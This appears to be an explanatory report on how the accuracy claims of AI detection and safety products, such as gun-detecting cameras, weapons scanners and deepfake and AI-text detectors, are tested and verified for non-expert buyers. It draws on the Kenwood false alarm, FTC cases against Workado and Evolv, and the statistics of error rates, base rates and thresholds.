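# Who checks the accuracy claims of AI detection and safety products sold to non-expert buyers

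## What is sold, who buys it, and why buyers cannot check it themselves

AI detection products, or detectors, sort things or people into two groups, flagged and not flagged. Different detectors look for forged video, essays written by chatbots, guns, gunshots, wanted faces or harmful chatbot replies. Police forces, schools and public procurement offices buy them, and courts have to decide how far to trust the results. Vendors advertise accuracy figures, but few of these buyers have the staff or data to test them. They rely on the vendor, an outside laboratory, a regulator or sometimes a judge to have done so.

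A mistake often harms someone who had no part in the purchase. On the evening of 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, a 16-year-old pupil, was waiting with friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. He had been eating a bag of Doritos. The school used Gun Detect, software from the Virginia company Omnilert that searches surveillance video for objects resembling firearms, and it flagged him. In BBC News' *Armed police handcuff teen after AI mistakes crisp packet for gun*, Allen describes about eight police cars and officers pointing guns at him. The officers handcuffed him, searched him and found no weapon.

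By then the school system had already cancelled the alert. According to the timeline in *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026), Omnilert issued the alert at 7:04 p.m., after its own monitoring staff had looked at the image and passed it on. By 7:06 the district's safety officials and a police representative had reviewed the pictures, seen no threat and cancelled the alert. At 7:17 the principal, who had missed the cancellation, contacted the school's police officer, who called the local precinct. The first patrol officer arrived at 7:23. Maryland's Inspector General for Education later found that anyone who zoomed in on the picture on a phone could easily overlook the cancellation message, The Baltimore Banner reported.

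Omnilert told BBC News that "the process functioned as intended". That is accurate if the process is meant to pass on anything that might be a gun and let people decide. But one of those people was a reviewer at Omnilert, who let the image through. In November 2026 four students, including Allen, sued the company, the county, school officials and police officers. They allege that officials deployed the technology with "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts" (Griffith, 2026, *Students sue Baltimore County schools*).

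### The products

Gun-detecting cameras are one of seven product classes that non-expert buyers commonly meet:

- Deepfake detectors are programs trained on genuine and synthetic images, audio or video. They score a new file by how closely it resembles the synthetic examples.
- AI-text detectors score a piece of writing on statistical traits, such as how easily a language model could have predicted each next word.
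- Weapons scanners are gates at the entrance to a school or stadium. They measure how objects on a passing person disturb an electromagnetic field and compare the disturbance with patterns typical of weapons.
- Gun-detecting cameras run ordinary surveillance video through software that picks out gun-like shapes near people.
- Gunshot sensors are microphones spread over a neighbourhood. Software classifies a loud bang and works out its location from the small differences in arrival time at each microphone.
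- Face recognition converts a face into a string of numbers and looks for the closest strings in a database of known faces.
- Chatbot filters are usually a second model that reads what the user types and what the chatbot answers, and blocks whatever scores as harmful.

Nearly all of these products compute a score and flag an item if its score is above a threshold, which somebody has to choose. A lower threshold catches more guns but also flags more harmless items, such as bags of crisps.

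Many vendors also have people review what the software flags, which makes it harder to say what the product is. Baltimore County allocated $560,000 a year for Omnilert's monitoring service alone, and by the inspector general's count that service filtered out 96 percent of the objects the software flagged. Of the alerts that reached the district between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1 percent required a call to the police. If the two figures cover the same period, fewer than four in every 10,000 initial flags required such a call. Matthews points out that some alerts involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a second look, so the students' inference of a false-alarm rate above 99 percent does not follow. The same cameras could have quite different accuracy figures, depending on whether "the system" means the software, the software plus Omnilert's staff, or both plus the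 district's own reviewers.

### The parties, and what an error costs each of them

The developer knows the most about the detector because it chose the training data, usually sets or recommends the threshold, and can see failures across all its customers. A false alarm at one school does the developer very little harm unless the case reaches the news or a court.

A reseller or installer often sits between the developer and the buyer, and knows the site but not the model. Knowledge of the site matters because a camera detector's performance depends heavily on where the camera is placed. In January 2025 a 17-year-old shot and killed a fellow student at Antioch High School in Nashville, which had Omnilert's gun detection software. A student injured in the attack has sued both Omnilert and the company that installed and maintained the system, alleging that the software was running but failed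 to flag the handgun, and that Omnilert had not adequately disclosed the limits set by camera placement, lighting, distance and how much of the weapon is visible. No court has ruled on those claims. If they are right, the school needed to combine the developer's knowledge of those limits with the installer's knowledge of the building.

The buyer knows its needs, its budget and what the salesperson told it. Baltimore County's schools signed a three-year, $2.6 million contract. Campus Security Today's *Maryland School District to Deploy Omnilert AI Active Shooter Solution* (2023) described the purchase, then covering 7,000 cameras, as the largest deployment of its kind in the country; the inspector general later counted 9,500. A buyer on that scale could lose money and public trust, and it has a reason to defend its choice. After the Kenwood incident, school officials first said the system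 had worked as intended, and the district announced retraining about a week later.

Operators, such as principals, patrol officers and teachers with flagged essays, act on the output. They typically see one result at a time and have minutes to respond. Fifteen people received the Kenwood alert, ten of them in the police department. The district told the inspector general's investigators that administrators had been trained in person before the system went live, but it produced no attendance logs and the investigators could not confirm the training. Principals probably lean towards forwarding alerts, because they would rather risk brief embarrassment over a false alarm than have to live with deaths after ignoring a real gun.

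A tester, where there is one, knows how the detector performed on a test set (a collection of items with known answers), but not how it performs in the buyer's building. The tester loses some reputation if its verdict is wrong, and if the vendor is paying, it may lose the next contract over a harsh verdict.

Allen, the person being judged, was the only one who knew for certain what he was holding, but he had no say in the purchase, the threshold or the response. His grandfather told The Baltimore Banner that Allen is in therapy and avoids the benches where the officers found him.

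### Why using a detector does not reveal how good it is

Even after two years and thousands of alerts, a school district usually does not know whether its detector works. To learn from that experience, it would have to find out whether the detector was right about each item.

The Kenwood alert is unusual because the truth came out within the hour. An essay flagged by an AI-text detector is more typical. The student denies using a chatbot, nobody watched the student write, and the school has only the score and the denial to go on. A suspect video may have no surviving original to compare it with. Officers who answer a gunshot alert and find an empty street cannot tell whether the sound was a firework or a shot fired by someone who has since left. If the buyer treats the flag as proof, for instance by punishing the student, the case goes into the records as a success.

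Misses are even harder to learn from, because nobody examines what the detector did not flag, such as a machine-written essay that is graded as usual or a wanted man who walks past a camera. Guns are also rare in any one school, so a camera that has raised no alarm all year may be working perfectly or not at all. A miss generally comes to light only after something like the Antioch shooting. The inspector general's two percentages for Baltimore County both describe alerts, so they cannot show whether the cameras missed any guns.

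The vendor's own filtering hides another part of the record from buyers. Baltimore County's staff never had to deal with the 96 percent of flags that Omnilert's monitors threw out, so they learned how the combined service performs but little about the software itself. Vendors also update their models, so a buyer's experience from last year may be with a version no longer in use.

Buyers can do some testing themselves. A safety officer could carry a replica pistol past a camera 20 times, which is worth doing because it would expose a badly placed camera in an afternoon. But even if the software detected the pistol every time, the result would still be consistent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, with missing about 14 percent of guns. The test also would not measure how often the software will flag umbrellas and phones over a school year.

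A description of how the detector works also doesn't establish whether it is biased. Allen is Black, and his family asked whether racial bias played a part. The inspector general concluded that the system "did not show any bias", reasoning that the software does not use race or gender and analyzes only a moving object. But software that is never given a person's race can still make more mistakes about some groups than others, for example if there is less contrast between dark skin and a dark object. It is not known whether Gun Detect does this, and only a test that compares error rates between groups would show it.

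### Credence goods

AI detection and safety products are what economists call credence goods, whose quality is expensive to judge even after purchase. Darby and Karni added this category in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973). In 1970, Phillip Nelson had distinguished search goods, such as clothes, which shoppers can judge before they pay, from experience goods, such as wine, which they can judge after use. A large enough trial would show how good a detector is, but it would cost more than most single buyers will spend, which is the basic argument for having someone test on behalf of many buyers.

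The standard example is car repair. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) begins with the familiar advice to have the mechanic put the replaced part in the trunk of the car. The old part is evidence that the mechanic replaced something, and an owner who knows about engines can also see whether it needed replacing. The buyer of an AI detector has no comparable part to inspect.

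The literature uses the term "credence good" in two ways. In the first, customers do not know what they need, but they find out afterwards whether it worked, as when a repaired car runs. In the second, customers know what they want but cannot observe whether they got it, as with organic vegetables or dolphin-friendly tuna. Detectors mostly fit the second sense. A school district knows that it wants to detect guns but cannot see whether the product it bought can do so.

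The obvious hope is that the market sorts this out, with bad vendors losing their reputation and then their customers. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, tested that hope in a laboratory experiment with 936 participants, using the car-repair version. Each buyer had either a minor or a serious problem, and only the seller learned which. The seller then chose a cheap or an expensive treatment and charged for one of them. A buyer with a serious problem who got the cheap treatment received nothing of value. The experimenters switched four conditions on and off, giving 16 combinations:

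- liability, under which the seller had to provide a sufficient treatment
- verifiability, under which the seller could charge only for the treatment actually provided
- reputation, under which buyers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before
- competition, under which buyers could choose between sellers

In theory, either liability or verifiability should be enough to make the market efficient. In the experiment, liability made a crucial difference, while verifiability had at most a small effect and reputation had little influence. Competition lowered prices and increased trade, but without liability it did not make the market more efficient, because sellers often provided too little.

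A laboratory game differs from a school board's purchase of a detector, but the differences mostly make things look worse for detectors. Buyers in the game learned whether their problem had been solved, and reputations based on that information still had little effect. Detector buyers often don't learn even that. The encouraging result about liability may not carry over either, because the game's rules prevented liable sellers from undertreating anyone. Outside the game, someone has to show that the detector was not good enough, which requires a test.

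### The chain of checks

Other industries have long dealt with products that are hard to judge, and they have a settled vocabulary for doing so. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a glossary from two international standards organisations, defines much of that vocabulary. An electric coffee pot can illustrate the main terms.

Validation means showing by test that a method performs well enough for a stated use. The manufacturer might run a batch of pots for hundreds of hours to show that the automatic cut-off prevents overheating in a home kitchen. This validates the cut-off for home kitchens; a café that keeps the pot on all day would need another test. (The definition in ISO/IEC is looser and asks for confirmation that a specific intended use is plausible. For someone buying a detector the stricter sense is the useful one.)

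Certification is a third party's statement that a product meets a written standard, for example that a coffee pot meets one for electrical safety. If the manufacturer makes the statement itself, it is called a declaration. Accreditation is a formal finding that a laboratory or certifier is competent to do stated work. The accreditor examines the people who test coffee pots and does not vouch for any particular pot. Conformity assessment is any procedure, including self-assessment, that shows a product meets a standard or a law.

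Carnahan and Phelps (2018) explain in *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that a standard covering only a coffee pot's cord gives no assurance about its heating element. Similarly, a vendor whose detector misses half the guns could still hold a genuine certificate under ISO 27001, because that standard covers how a company manages information security, not how accurate its products are.

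Who makes the statement also matters. According to Carnahan and Phelps, a supplier's own declaration is generally suitable when a faulty product would do little harm, or when penalties and recalls can deal with it. The first condition clearly does not hold for a product that can send armed police to a school. Hiring a consultant does not necessarily make the assessment independent, because ISO/IEC still counts it as first-party if the consultant acts for the provider and under its control.

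The first check on a detector's accuracy is the vendor's in-house test, which produces the figure the vendor advertises. Outside researchers sometimes run their own tests, and for some product classes government laboratories run blind tests, in which the vendor has not seen the items or the answers. Accreditors assess laboratories and, through a peer assessment system, other accreditors. Purchasing rules determine which of these results a public buyer has to ask for. Regulators and courts usually get involved late, after a complaint or an injury. Each party tends to trust the checks made before its own. An accreditor does not normally rerun a laboratory's tests, and a judge who is impressed by the accreditation may be relying on a measurement that nobody outside the vendor has repeated.

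## What an accuracy figure says and leaves out

A claim that a deepfake detector is "95 percent accurate" combines four counts into one number. Every file in a test set is either fake or genuine, and the detector either flags it or doesn't, so there are two ways to be right and two ways to be wrong. Statisticians put the four counts in a two-by-two table called the confusion matrix. *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score* (Chicco and Jurman, 2020) defines the usual measures from this table.

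| | Detector flags it | Detector does not flag it |
|---|---|---|
| File is fake | true positive (TP) | false negative (FN), a miss |
| File is genuine | false positive (FP), a false alarm | true negative (TN) |

A "positive" here is just a flagged file. Four measures matter most to a buyer:

- Accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN), the share of all files that the detector gets right.
- False positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of genuine files that it flags.
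- False negative rate = FN / (FN + TP), the share of fakes that it misses.
- Positive predictive value, or precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged files that really are fake.

Each error rate uses only one row of the table, so it stays the same if the tester adds more fakes of the same kind. Accuracy and positive predictive value use both rows and can change with the proportion of fakes in the test. A teacher with a flagged essay needs the positive predictive value, but the brochure is more likely to give accuracy.

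### When the thing sought is rare

Suppose a detector examines 10,000 files and is right on 95 percent of the fakes and 95 percent of the genuine files. The results depend heavily on the base rate, which is the share of the files that are fake.

| | 100 of 10,000 are fake | 5,000 of 10,000 are fake |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes flagged | 95 | 4,750 |
| Genuine files flagged | 495 | 250 |
| All flags | 590 | 5,000 |
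| Share of flags that are right | 16% | 95% |
| Accuracy | 95% | 95% |

A flagged file is 95 percent likely to be fake only in the second case. Taking "95 percent accurate" to mean this in every case is the base-rate fallacy. Stefan Axelsson warned about it in a 2000 paper on software that looks for network intruders. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) revisits his warning and argues that the problem persists.

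Some buyers could still use the detector in the first case. Only 5 of the 9,410 unflagged files are fake, so a newsroom could set the unflagged files aside and have people examine the 590 flagged ones. But if a school's essay detector produced the same results and the school disciplined every student it flagged, it would punish 495 innocent students along with 95 guilty ones.

For other numbers, let b be the base rate, c the share of fakes that the detector catches and f its false positive rate. Then:

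Positive predictive value = cb / (cb + f(1 − b))

Base rates can be far below 1 percent. *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (2020) suggests that fewer than one video in a million may be a deepfake in realistic conditions. At one in a million, the detector above would raise about 50,000 false alarms for every deepfake it screened.

In *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026) consider a hypothetical defence against impersonation on calls that stops 90 percent of attacks and wrongly interrupts 1 percent of honest conversations. If one conversation in 100 is an attack, 47.6 percent of its interventions are justified. At one in 1,000 the figure is 8.3 percent, and at one in 10,000 it is 0.9 percent. At the one-in-1,000 rate, catching every attack would raise the figure only to about 9 percent, whereas cutting false alarms to a tenth would raise it to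 47.4 percent. For rare events, a buyer should usually care more about the false positive rate than about the last few missed attacks.

The effect is also large when the detector is weak and the target is fairly common. *The politics of deceptive borders* (2019) applies the same arithmetic to iBorderCtrl, a lie detector for border checks, using a catch rate of about 74 percent and a false positive rate of about 24 percent. If 5 percent of travellers lie, fewer than 14 percent of the travellers the system flags are lying.

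Buyers seldom know their base rate precisely. Ho and colleagues recommend calculating the result for a range of plausible base rates. They also note that a buyer can raise the effective base rate by running the detector only where a fake would matter most, such as before a large payment.

### Combining a flag with other evidence

The likelihood ratio measures how much evidence a flag provides, separately from what the buyer already knew. It is the share of fakes that the detector flags divided by the share of genuine files that it flags, here 0.95 / 0.05 = 19. The detector is 19 times as likely to flag a fake file as a genuine one.

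Multiplying the ratio by the odds before the test gives the odds after a flag. If one file in 100 is fake, the odds are 1 to 99, and a flag raises them to 19 to 99. This is a probability of 19 / (19 + 99), or 16 percent, as in the table. If half the files are fake, the odds start at 1 to 1 and a flag raises them to 19 to 1, a probability of 95 percent.

Further evidence multiplies the odds in the same way. If the account that posted the video is a day old, and such accounts are ten times as common behind fakes as behind genuine videos, the odds become 190 to 99, a probability of 66 percent. Multiplying like this is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent once we know whether the file is fake. A second detector with the same error rates would multiply the odds by another 19 if its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's. But two detectors trained on similar data may well misjudge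 the same files, and if the second always agrees with the first, its flag adds nothing. Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* that apparently independent checks can fail together when someone passes a file through a generative model again.

According to *Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection using Artifact-Specific Experts and Calibrated Detection Scores* (2026), a forensic examiner supplies the likelihood ratio, and the court sets the threshold for a decision based on the prior odds and how serious each kind of mistake would be. A detector's raw score between 0 and 1 is not a likelihood ratio until someone converts it using files with known answers.

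### How the mix of a test set inflates a score

A tester can change a detector's accuracy without touching the detector, simply by changing the proportion of fakes. Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues (2026), in *VendorBench-100*, assembled 79 fakes and 21 genuine images. A program that answers "fake" every time, without looking at the image, is right on 79 percent of them. It does even better on F1, a popular score that combines precision with the share of fakes caught:

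F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) = 158 / (158 + 21 + 0) = 0.88

This formula leaves out correctly cleared files (TN). Chicco and Jurman also point out that swapping the classes changes F1. With "genuine" as the positive class, the same program scores 0. Leaving out TN benefits real systems too. GLM-5.2, a general-purpose AI model that Deshmukh and colleagues prompted to act as a detector, flagged all 21 genuine images and still had an F1 of 0.83.

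The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) uses all four counts. It runs from −1, for a detector that is always wrong, to 1, for one that is always right, and tossing a coin scores 0 on average:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

For the always-"fake" program, TP is 79, FP is 21, and TN and FN are both 0. The top of the fraction and the last bracket under the root are therefore both 0, and 0/0 has no value. Chicco and Jurman solve this by replacing TN and FN with the same tiny number. The MCC is about 0.010 when that number is 0.01 and about 0.001 when it is 0.0001. The MCC keeps falling towards 0 as the number shrinks, so they set it to 0. This also fits the meaning of a correlation, because an answer that never varies cannot help anyone tell which images are fake.

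The MCC still depends on the mix of real and fake files. The detector from the base-rate example has an MCC of 0.90 when half the files are fake and 0.38 when one in 100 is, even though its error rates are the same in both cases. The MCC is good for identifying useless programs, but it can't replace the two error rates.

A detector that gives every text the same answer can appear in official tests too. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran a pilot test of detectors for AI-written summaries. Lee and Iyer (2025) report in *NIST GenAI (pilot) Text-to-Text Evaluation Results* that one submission gave every text the maximum score of 1. The pilot's largest test set held 1,503 AI summaries and 180 human ones, so a detector that labelled every text as AI would have been 89 percent accurate on that set.

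The mix of AI and human texts in a test set can even determine which of two detectors has the higher accuracy. Morloher, Reschke and Mady (2026), in *Specificity Bias and the Wikipedia Paradox*, trained research detectors for AI-written text and tested them on 3,597 AI-written news articles and 1,199 human ones. One detector caught nearly all the AI articles but flagged 43 percent of the human ones. Another flagged only one human article but caught just 48 percent of the AI ones. On this set, the first detector's accuracy was about 89 percent and the second's was 61. With the same error rates but three human articles for every AI one, the second would be more accurate, by about 87 percent to 67. A school would probably want the second detector whatever the mix, because a false accusation is a worse mistake there than a missed AI text.

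### Thresholds, ROC curves and AUC

Error rates change with the threshold. NIST's *A Tale of Two Errors* explains that no threshold suits every use, because a false positive rate that is acceptable for unlocking a phone could cause many disruptions a day at an airport.

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows a detector's performance at every threshold, with one point for each. *Best Practices in Testing and Reporting Performance of Biometric Devices* (Mansfield and Wayman, 2002) describes the curve as a plot of the false positive rate on the horizontal axis against the share of true cases caught on the vertical axis. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen fake scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine file. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

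The AUC measures only whether the scores are in the right order. If five genuine images score 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.08, and five fakes score 0.12, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.70, the AUC is a perfect 1 because every fake outscores every genuine image. But a product that flags images scoring above 0.5 would miss four of the five fakes. A threshold of 0.10 would catch them all without a false alarm.

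Commercial products come close to this pattern. Two that Deshmukh and colleagues tested had AUCs of 0.90 and 0.92 but caught only 30 and 35 percent of fakes at a threshold of 0.5. AUC is a reasonable measure for researchers comparing methods, because the threshold can be changed. But a buyer may be unable to change it, and would need many files already known to be real or fake to find a better one. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026) therefore treats the choice of threshold as part of the evaluation.

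It also matters when the tester chose the threshold. *Micro-Defects Expose Macro-Fakes* (2026) computes accuracy at whichever threshold best separates real from AI-generated images in the evaluation data itself. This is the accuracy the detector could have had with hindsight, which customers don't have. Morloher and colleagues include a fairer procedure, in which they set thresholds on separate data and freeze them before the test.

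The AUC also counts parts of the curve that nobody would use, a weakness that *DACTYL* (2025), a study of AI-text detection, points out. In an extreme case, a detector might score 90 percent of human essays below every AI essay and the other 10 percent above every AI essay. Its AUC would be 0.9, which sounds good, but to catch even one AI essay, a school would have to flag a tenth of its honest students. Reporting the share of AI essays caught at a fixed false positive rate, such as 1 percent, would show the problem, because that share would be zero.

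Users also tend to read a score of 0.9 as a 90 percent chance that the file is fake. A detector is well calibrated if its scores match the actual chances in this way. *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (2026) observes that researchers overwhelmingly report accuracy and AUC, which do not measure calibration. Even a well-calibrated detector is calibrated only for a particular base rate, the share of files that are fake. If 0.9 means a 90 percent chance on a test set that is half fake, a fake file is nine times as likely as a real one to get that score. Where only one file in 100 is fake, the odds that a file with that score is fake are 9 to 99, a chance of about 8 percent.

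### Files the detector declines to judge

Many detectors can return "inconclusive" or reject a file as too short or too blurred. This is often sensible, but it raises the accuracy figure if the tester leaves those files out. Suppose a detector is right on 95 percent of 800 easy files and 60 percent of 200 hard ones, for an overall accuracy of 88 percent. If it rejects all the hard files and the tester leaves them out, its accuracy rises to 95 percent, although it is no better at telling fakes from genuine files. It now gives a correct answer on 760 of the 1,000 files, down from 880.

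Testers of fingerprint and face systems have long measured this separately, as the "failure to acquire" rate. Mansfield and Wayman note that stricter quality control can reduce matching errors while increasing these failures. They count the failures in the rate at which a system wrongly rejects people, since a person whose finger the scanner cannot read is still refused entry. Deshmukh and colleagues leave refusals out of their scores but publish the share of images on which each detector gave an answer, so readers can at least see how often it gave none.

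A detector will probably refuse to classify some kinds of files more often than others. If a police force mostly receives compressed clips from messaging apps, the detector could refuse a large share of them, even if it refused almost nothing in a test on clean video.

### How much a small test can show

Several detectors in VendorBench-100 raised no false alarms on its 21 genuine images, but their true false-alarm rates may still be above zero. A detector with a false-alarm rate of p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of raising no false alarms on n genuine images. A detector that wrongly flags one genuine image in ten would therefore have about an 11 percent chance of raising none on 21 images.

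The usual upper limit is the rate at which the chance of a clean result drops to 5 percent. Carter and Woolson (2004) derive it in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, where the worry is a new drug that harms none of its first few patients:

Upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

A test with no false alarms on 21 genuine files is compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a true false positive rate as high as 13.3 percent. At that rate, if the detector catches 95 percent of fakes and one file in 100 is fake, only about 7 percent of its flags would be right, compared with all of them if it raised no false alarms.

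Iyer (2015), a NIST statistician, gives a "rule of 3" for tests of about 30 items or more. If n trials produce no errors, the true error rate is at most about 3/n. To support a claimed false positive rate of 0.1 percent, a vendor therefore needs to test at least 3,000 genuine items without a false alarm. When errors do occur, Mansfield and Wayman cite a "rule of 30", which says that a tester needs at least 30 errors to be 90 percent confident that the true rate is within 30 percent of the measured rate. If the error rate is around 1 percent, that takes about 3,000 items.

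Both rules assume that the items are independent, so they understate the uncertainty when items are related. Ten samples from each of 100 people give a tester less information than one sample from each of 1,000 people, and 500 clips cut from five videos may give hardly more than the five videos would. The formulas also account only for random sampling error, not for differences between the test items and the buyer's. For that reason, Lee and Iyer caution that their own results do not automatically carry over to real applications.

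### The minimum a claim must state

Ho and colleagues argue that a claim such as "99% accurate deepfake detection" should state which generators made the fakes, what the channel did to the files, the operating point (the threshold) and the base rate, and that public buyers can insist on this. Refusals, the product version and the date belong on the list too. At a minimum, a claim needs:

- Test items: how many of each class, where they came from, how someone established the right answers, and whether the developer had used any of them in training.
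- Base rate: the share of fakes in the test set, and the assumed share in use if the vendor quotes a positive predictive value.
- Threshold: its value, who chose it and on what data, and whether the product ships with it.
- Both error rates, with the counts behind them, so that a buyer can work out the uncertainty.
- Refusals: how many files of each class the detector declined, and whether the error rates include them.
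- Product version, since an update can change every other number.
- Date of the test, since newer generators may produce fakes unlike any in the test set.

All of this fits in a short paragraph, as in this invented example: "In March 2026 we tested version 4.2 at its shipped threshold of 0.7 on 6,000 phone videos, each from a different person and none used in training, after sending each through a messaging app. We made 3,000 of them into fakes with eight named generators. The detector flagged 2,610 fakes, missed 270 and declined 120. It flagged 30 genuine videos, cleared 2,850 and declined 120." From these figures, a buyer with similar videos can calculate that about 47 percent of flags would be right if 1 percent of its files are fake, and about 96 percent if 20 percent are.

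## How vendors test their own products, and what regulators found

A vendor produces the accuracy figure in its brochure by collecting test items, labeling each one with the right answer, setting a threshold and deciding which results to publish. Each step can raise the figure without anyone lying. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has investigated several such figures, and its case files describe in some detail how vendors produced them.

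### Four chances to raise the figure

The worst mistake in collecting test items is to reuse the files that trained the detector, since it may have memorised them. Most developers know to avoid this, but test items that merely resemble the training data are harder to avoid. A developer might download 10,000 fakes from one generator, train on 9,000 and test on the other 1,000. No file appears in both sets, but the detector has still been trained on thousands of fakes from the same generator. If that generator saves its files in an unusual way, the detector may have learned little more than to recognise the file format.

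Suppose a detector catches 98 percent of fakes from the generators in its training data and 60 percent of those from other generators. If nine in ten fakes in the test set come from familiar generators, it will catch 94 percent of the fakes in that set. In a newsroom where half the fakes come from unfamiliar generators, it would catch 79 percent.

Old fakes raise the figure for the same reason. The DeepFake Detection Challenge dataset came out in 2020, so a high score on it doesn't show how well a product detects fakes from generators released since. Vendors use public datasets like this one because they are free and already labelled, and because scores on well-known datasets are easy to compare. But developers can also train on these datasets, and a vendor can use published results to pick the easiest one before running any tests.

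Testers who make the fakes themselves know which files are fake. For files collected from the internet, someone has to judge which are genuine, and testers may be tempted to drop the ones the judges disagree about. Those files are probably hard for the detector too, so dropping them raises the score. A vendor can also rely on customers for labels, counting every result as correct unless a customer complains. The accuracy figure for ShotSpotter, a gunshot detection system, comes from a similar method.

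Besides setting the threshold with hindsight, a vendor can quote figures from different settings, such as the share of weapons caught at the most sensitive setting and the false alarm rate at the least sensitive one. Both figures would be true, but a customer could not get both results with the same setting.

Finally, the vendor chooses which test results to publish. If a detector is right 90 percent of the time and the vendor tests it on ten different sets of 100 files, the best of the ten results will typically be about 94 or 95 percent by luck alone. If the vendor publishes only that result, readers have no way of knowing about the other nine.

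The FTC's *Decision and Order* of August 2025 against Workado, which sold an AI-text detector, lists records that would expose most of these problems with vendors' own tests. For any claim about how well its detectors work, Workado must keep the test data, their sources, the number of items in each class, and intermediate analyses such as confusion matrices. It must also keep documents on how it prevented overlap between training and test data and why the test data suit the expected uses. A separate clause covers any test in the company's possession that contradicts the claim, including unpublished results. The order binds only Workado, but any buyer could ask any vendor for the same documents.

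### Workado: the right number for the wrong text

Workado, an Arizona company formerly called Content at Scale AI, sold unlimited use of its AI Content Detector for $49 a month. It advertised 98 percent accuracy, sometimes 98.3, on text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard. According to the FTC's *Complaint* against the company, Workado had not tested the underlying model on the kind of text its customers submitted. Students in Norway had built the model for an undergraduate thesis, trained it to tell human-written research abstracts from those written by ChatGPT, and put it online for anyone to use.

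The students' testing looks fairly careful. They kept the training data out of the test sets, tried the model on academic text, non-academic text and a mixture of the two, and published the results. Workado took the 98.3 percent figure from the results on academic text. On non-academic text, the model's best accuracy was 74.5 percent, and it caught only 53.2 percent of the AI-written items. Workado's customers were mostly marketers and other people writing ordinary prose, so the non-academic results were the relevant ones.

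The FTC then misreported the 53 percent figure. Its press release gave it as the detector's accuracy on general text, and an FTC director said the product "did no better than a coin toss". The figure is the share of AI-written text that the model caught, and a coin toss would also flag half of all human writing. If the 74.5 percent overall accuracy and the 53.2 percent come from the same test, and half the texts in it were AI-written, the model correctly cleared about 96 percent of the human texts. A flag would then be fairly strong evidence of AI writing, with a likelihood ratio of about 13, but a clean result would mean little. The detector would still not have helped a marketer who was paying to find out whether others could recognise AI-written copy, because it would have passed nearly half of that copy as human.

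Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The final order bars the company from making unsupported claims about how well its detectors work. The company also had to email its subscribers about the settlement.

### Evolv: the scanner, the knife and the outside report

Evolv Technologies, a Massachusetts company, makes Express, a walk-through scanner that it sold as a replacement for metal detectors. When the FTC sued in November 2024, the scanners were in more than 800 schools across 40 states. The agency alleged that Evolv had falsely claimed that Express would detect all weapons, ignore harmless personal items and cut labour costs by 70 percent compared with metal detectors. In a passage of the complaint quoted by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, the FTC argued that Express is itself a kind of metal detector because it detects only metallic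 objects.

The BBC's *AI scanner used in hundreds of US schools misses knives* reports that the school district in Utica, New York, bought the system for 13 schools in March 2022. On 31 October a student walked through the scanners at Proctor High School with a knife and stabbed an 18-year-old schoolmate several times. (The knife was seven inches long according to the FTC and more than nine according to the BBC.) The district replaced Proctor's scanners with ten metal detectors but said it could not afford to replace those at its other 12 schools. Staff at those schools later found three more knives on students, each time because someone had reported it.

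The FTC alleged that after the stabbing, school officials raised the scanners' sensitivity, which led to "a 50% false alarm rate". This could mean that half of the alarms were false or that half of the students scanned set off false alarms. KSL's *FTC settles with weapons detector company used in Utah schools* reports that this was double the earlier rate. If the figure is the share of unarmed students who set off an alarm, a school with 1,000 unarmed students went from searching about 250 of them each morning to about 500, which removes much of the labour saving that Evolv had advertised. In 2023 Evolv introduced a more sensitive setting to catch more knives, but warned that some would still get through and that schools might need extra staff. It also advised schools to add conveyor belts for harmless items, which makes the arrangement look much like a traditional checkpoint.

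Observations elsewhere suggest that Utica was not an isolated case. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (S.T.O.P.), a New York privacy group, worked with IPVM, a firm that analyses security equipment, to observe Evolv scanners at several of the city's museums and other venues. They found that the scanners wrongly flagged one visitor in four, and up to 54 percent on rainy days (S.T.O.P., 2024). S.T.O.P.'s observers also often saw operators ignore the alarms. A trial in New York's subway also produced many more false alarms than weapon detections.

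Some customers remain satisfied, including a Utah school district that told KSL its scanners were an "effective deterrent" and that fewer weapons had come onto campus since it installed them. A student who believes a scanner works may leave a knife at home, whether or not the scanner would detect it. But if the district is counting the weapons it finds, a scanner that misses knives would also lower the count.

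The National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security (NCS4), part of the University of Southern Mississippi, tested Evolv's Express scanner at a stadium in Columbus, Ohio, in 2021. Its public report of March 2022 gave the system a score of 2.84 out of 3, and Evolv called this validation by a "fully independent third party". IPVM's *NCS4's Secretly Paid-For, Manipulated Research Results*, based on more than 1,000 pages of documents, reports that Evolv paid for the exercise, about $20,000 by two sources' estimates, and wrote the first draft of the scoring criteria. It also reports that Evolv proposed changes over at least 14 drafts of the report, until the public version contained little about weapons the scanner had missed.

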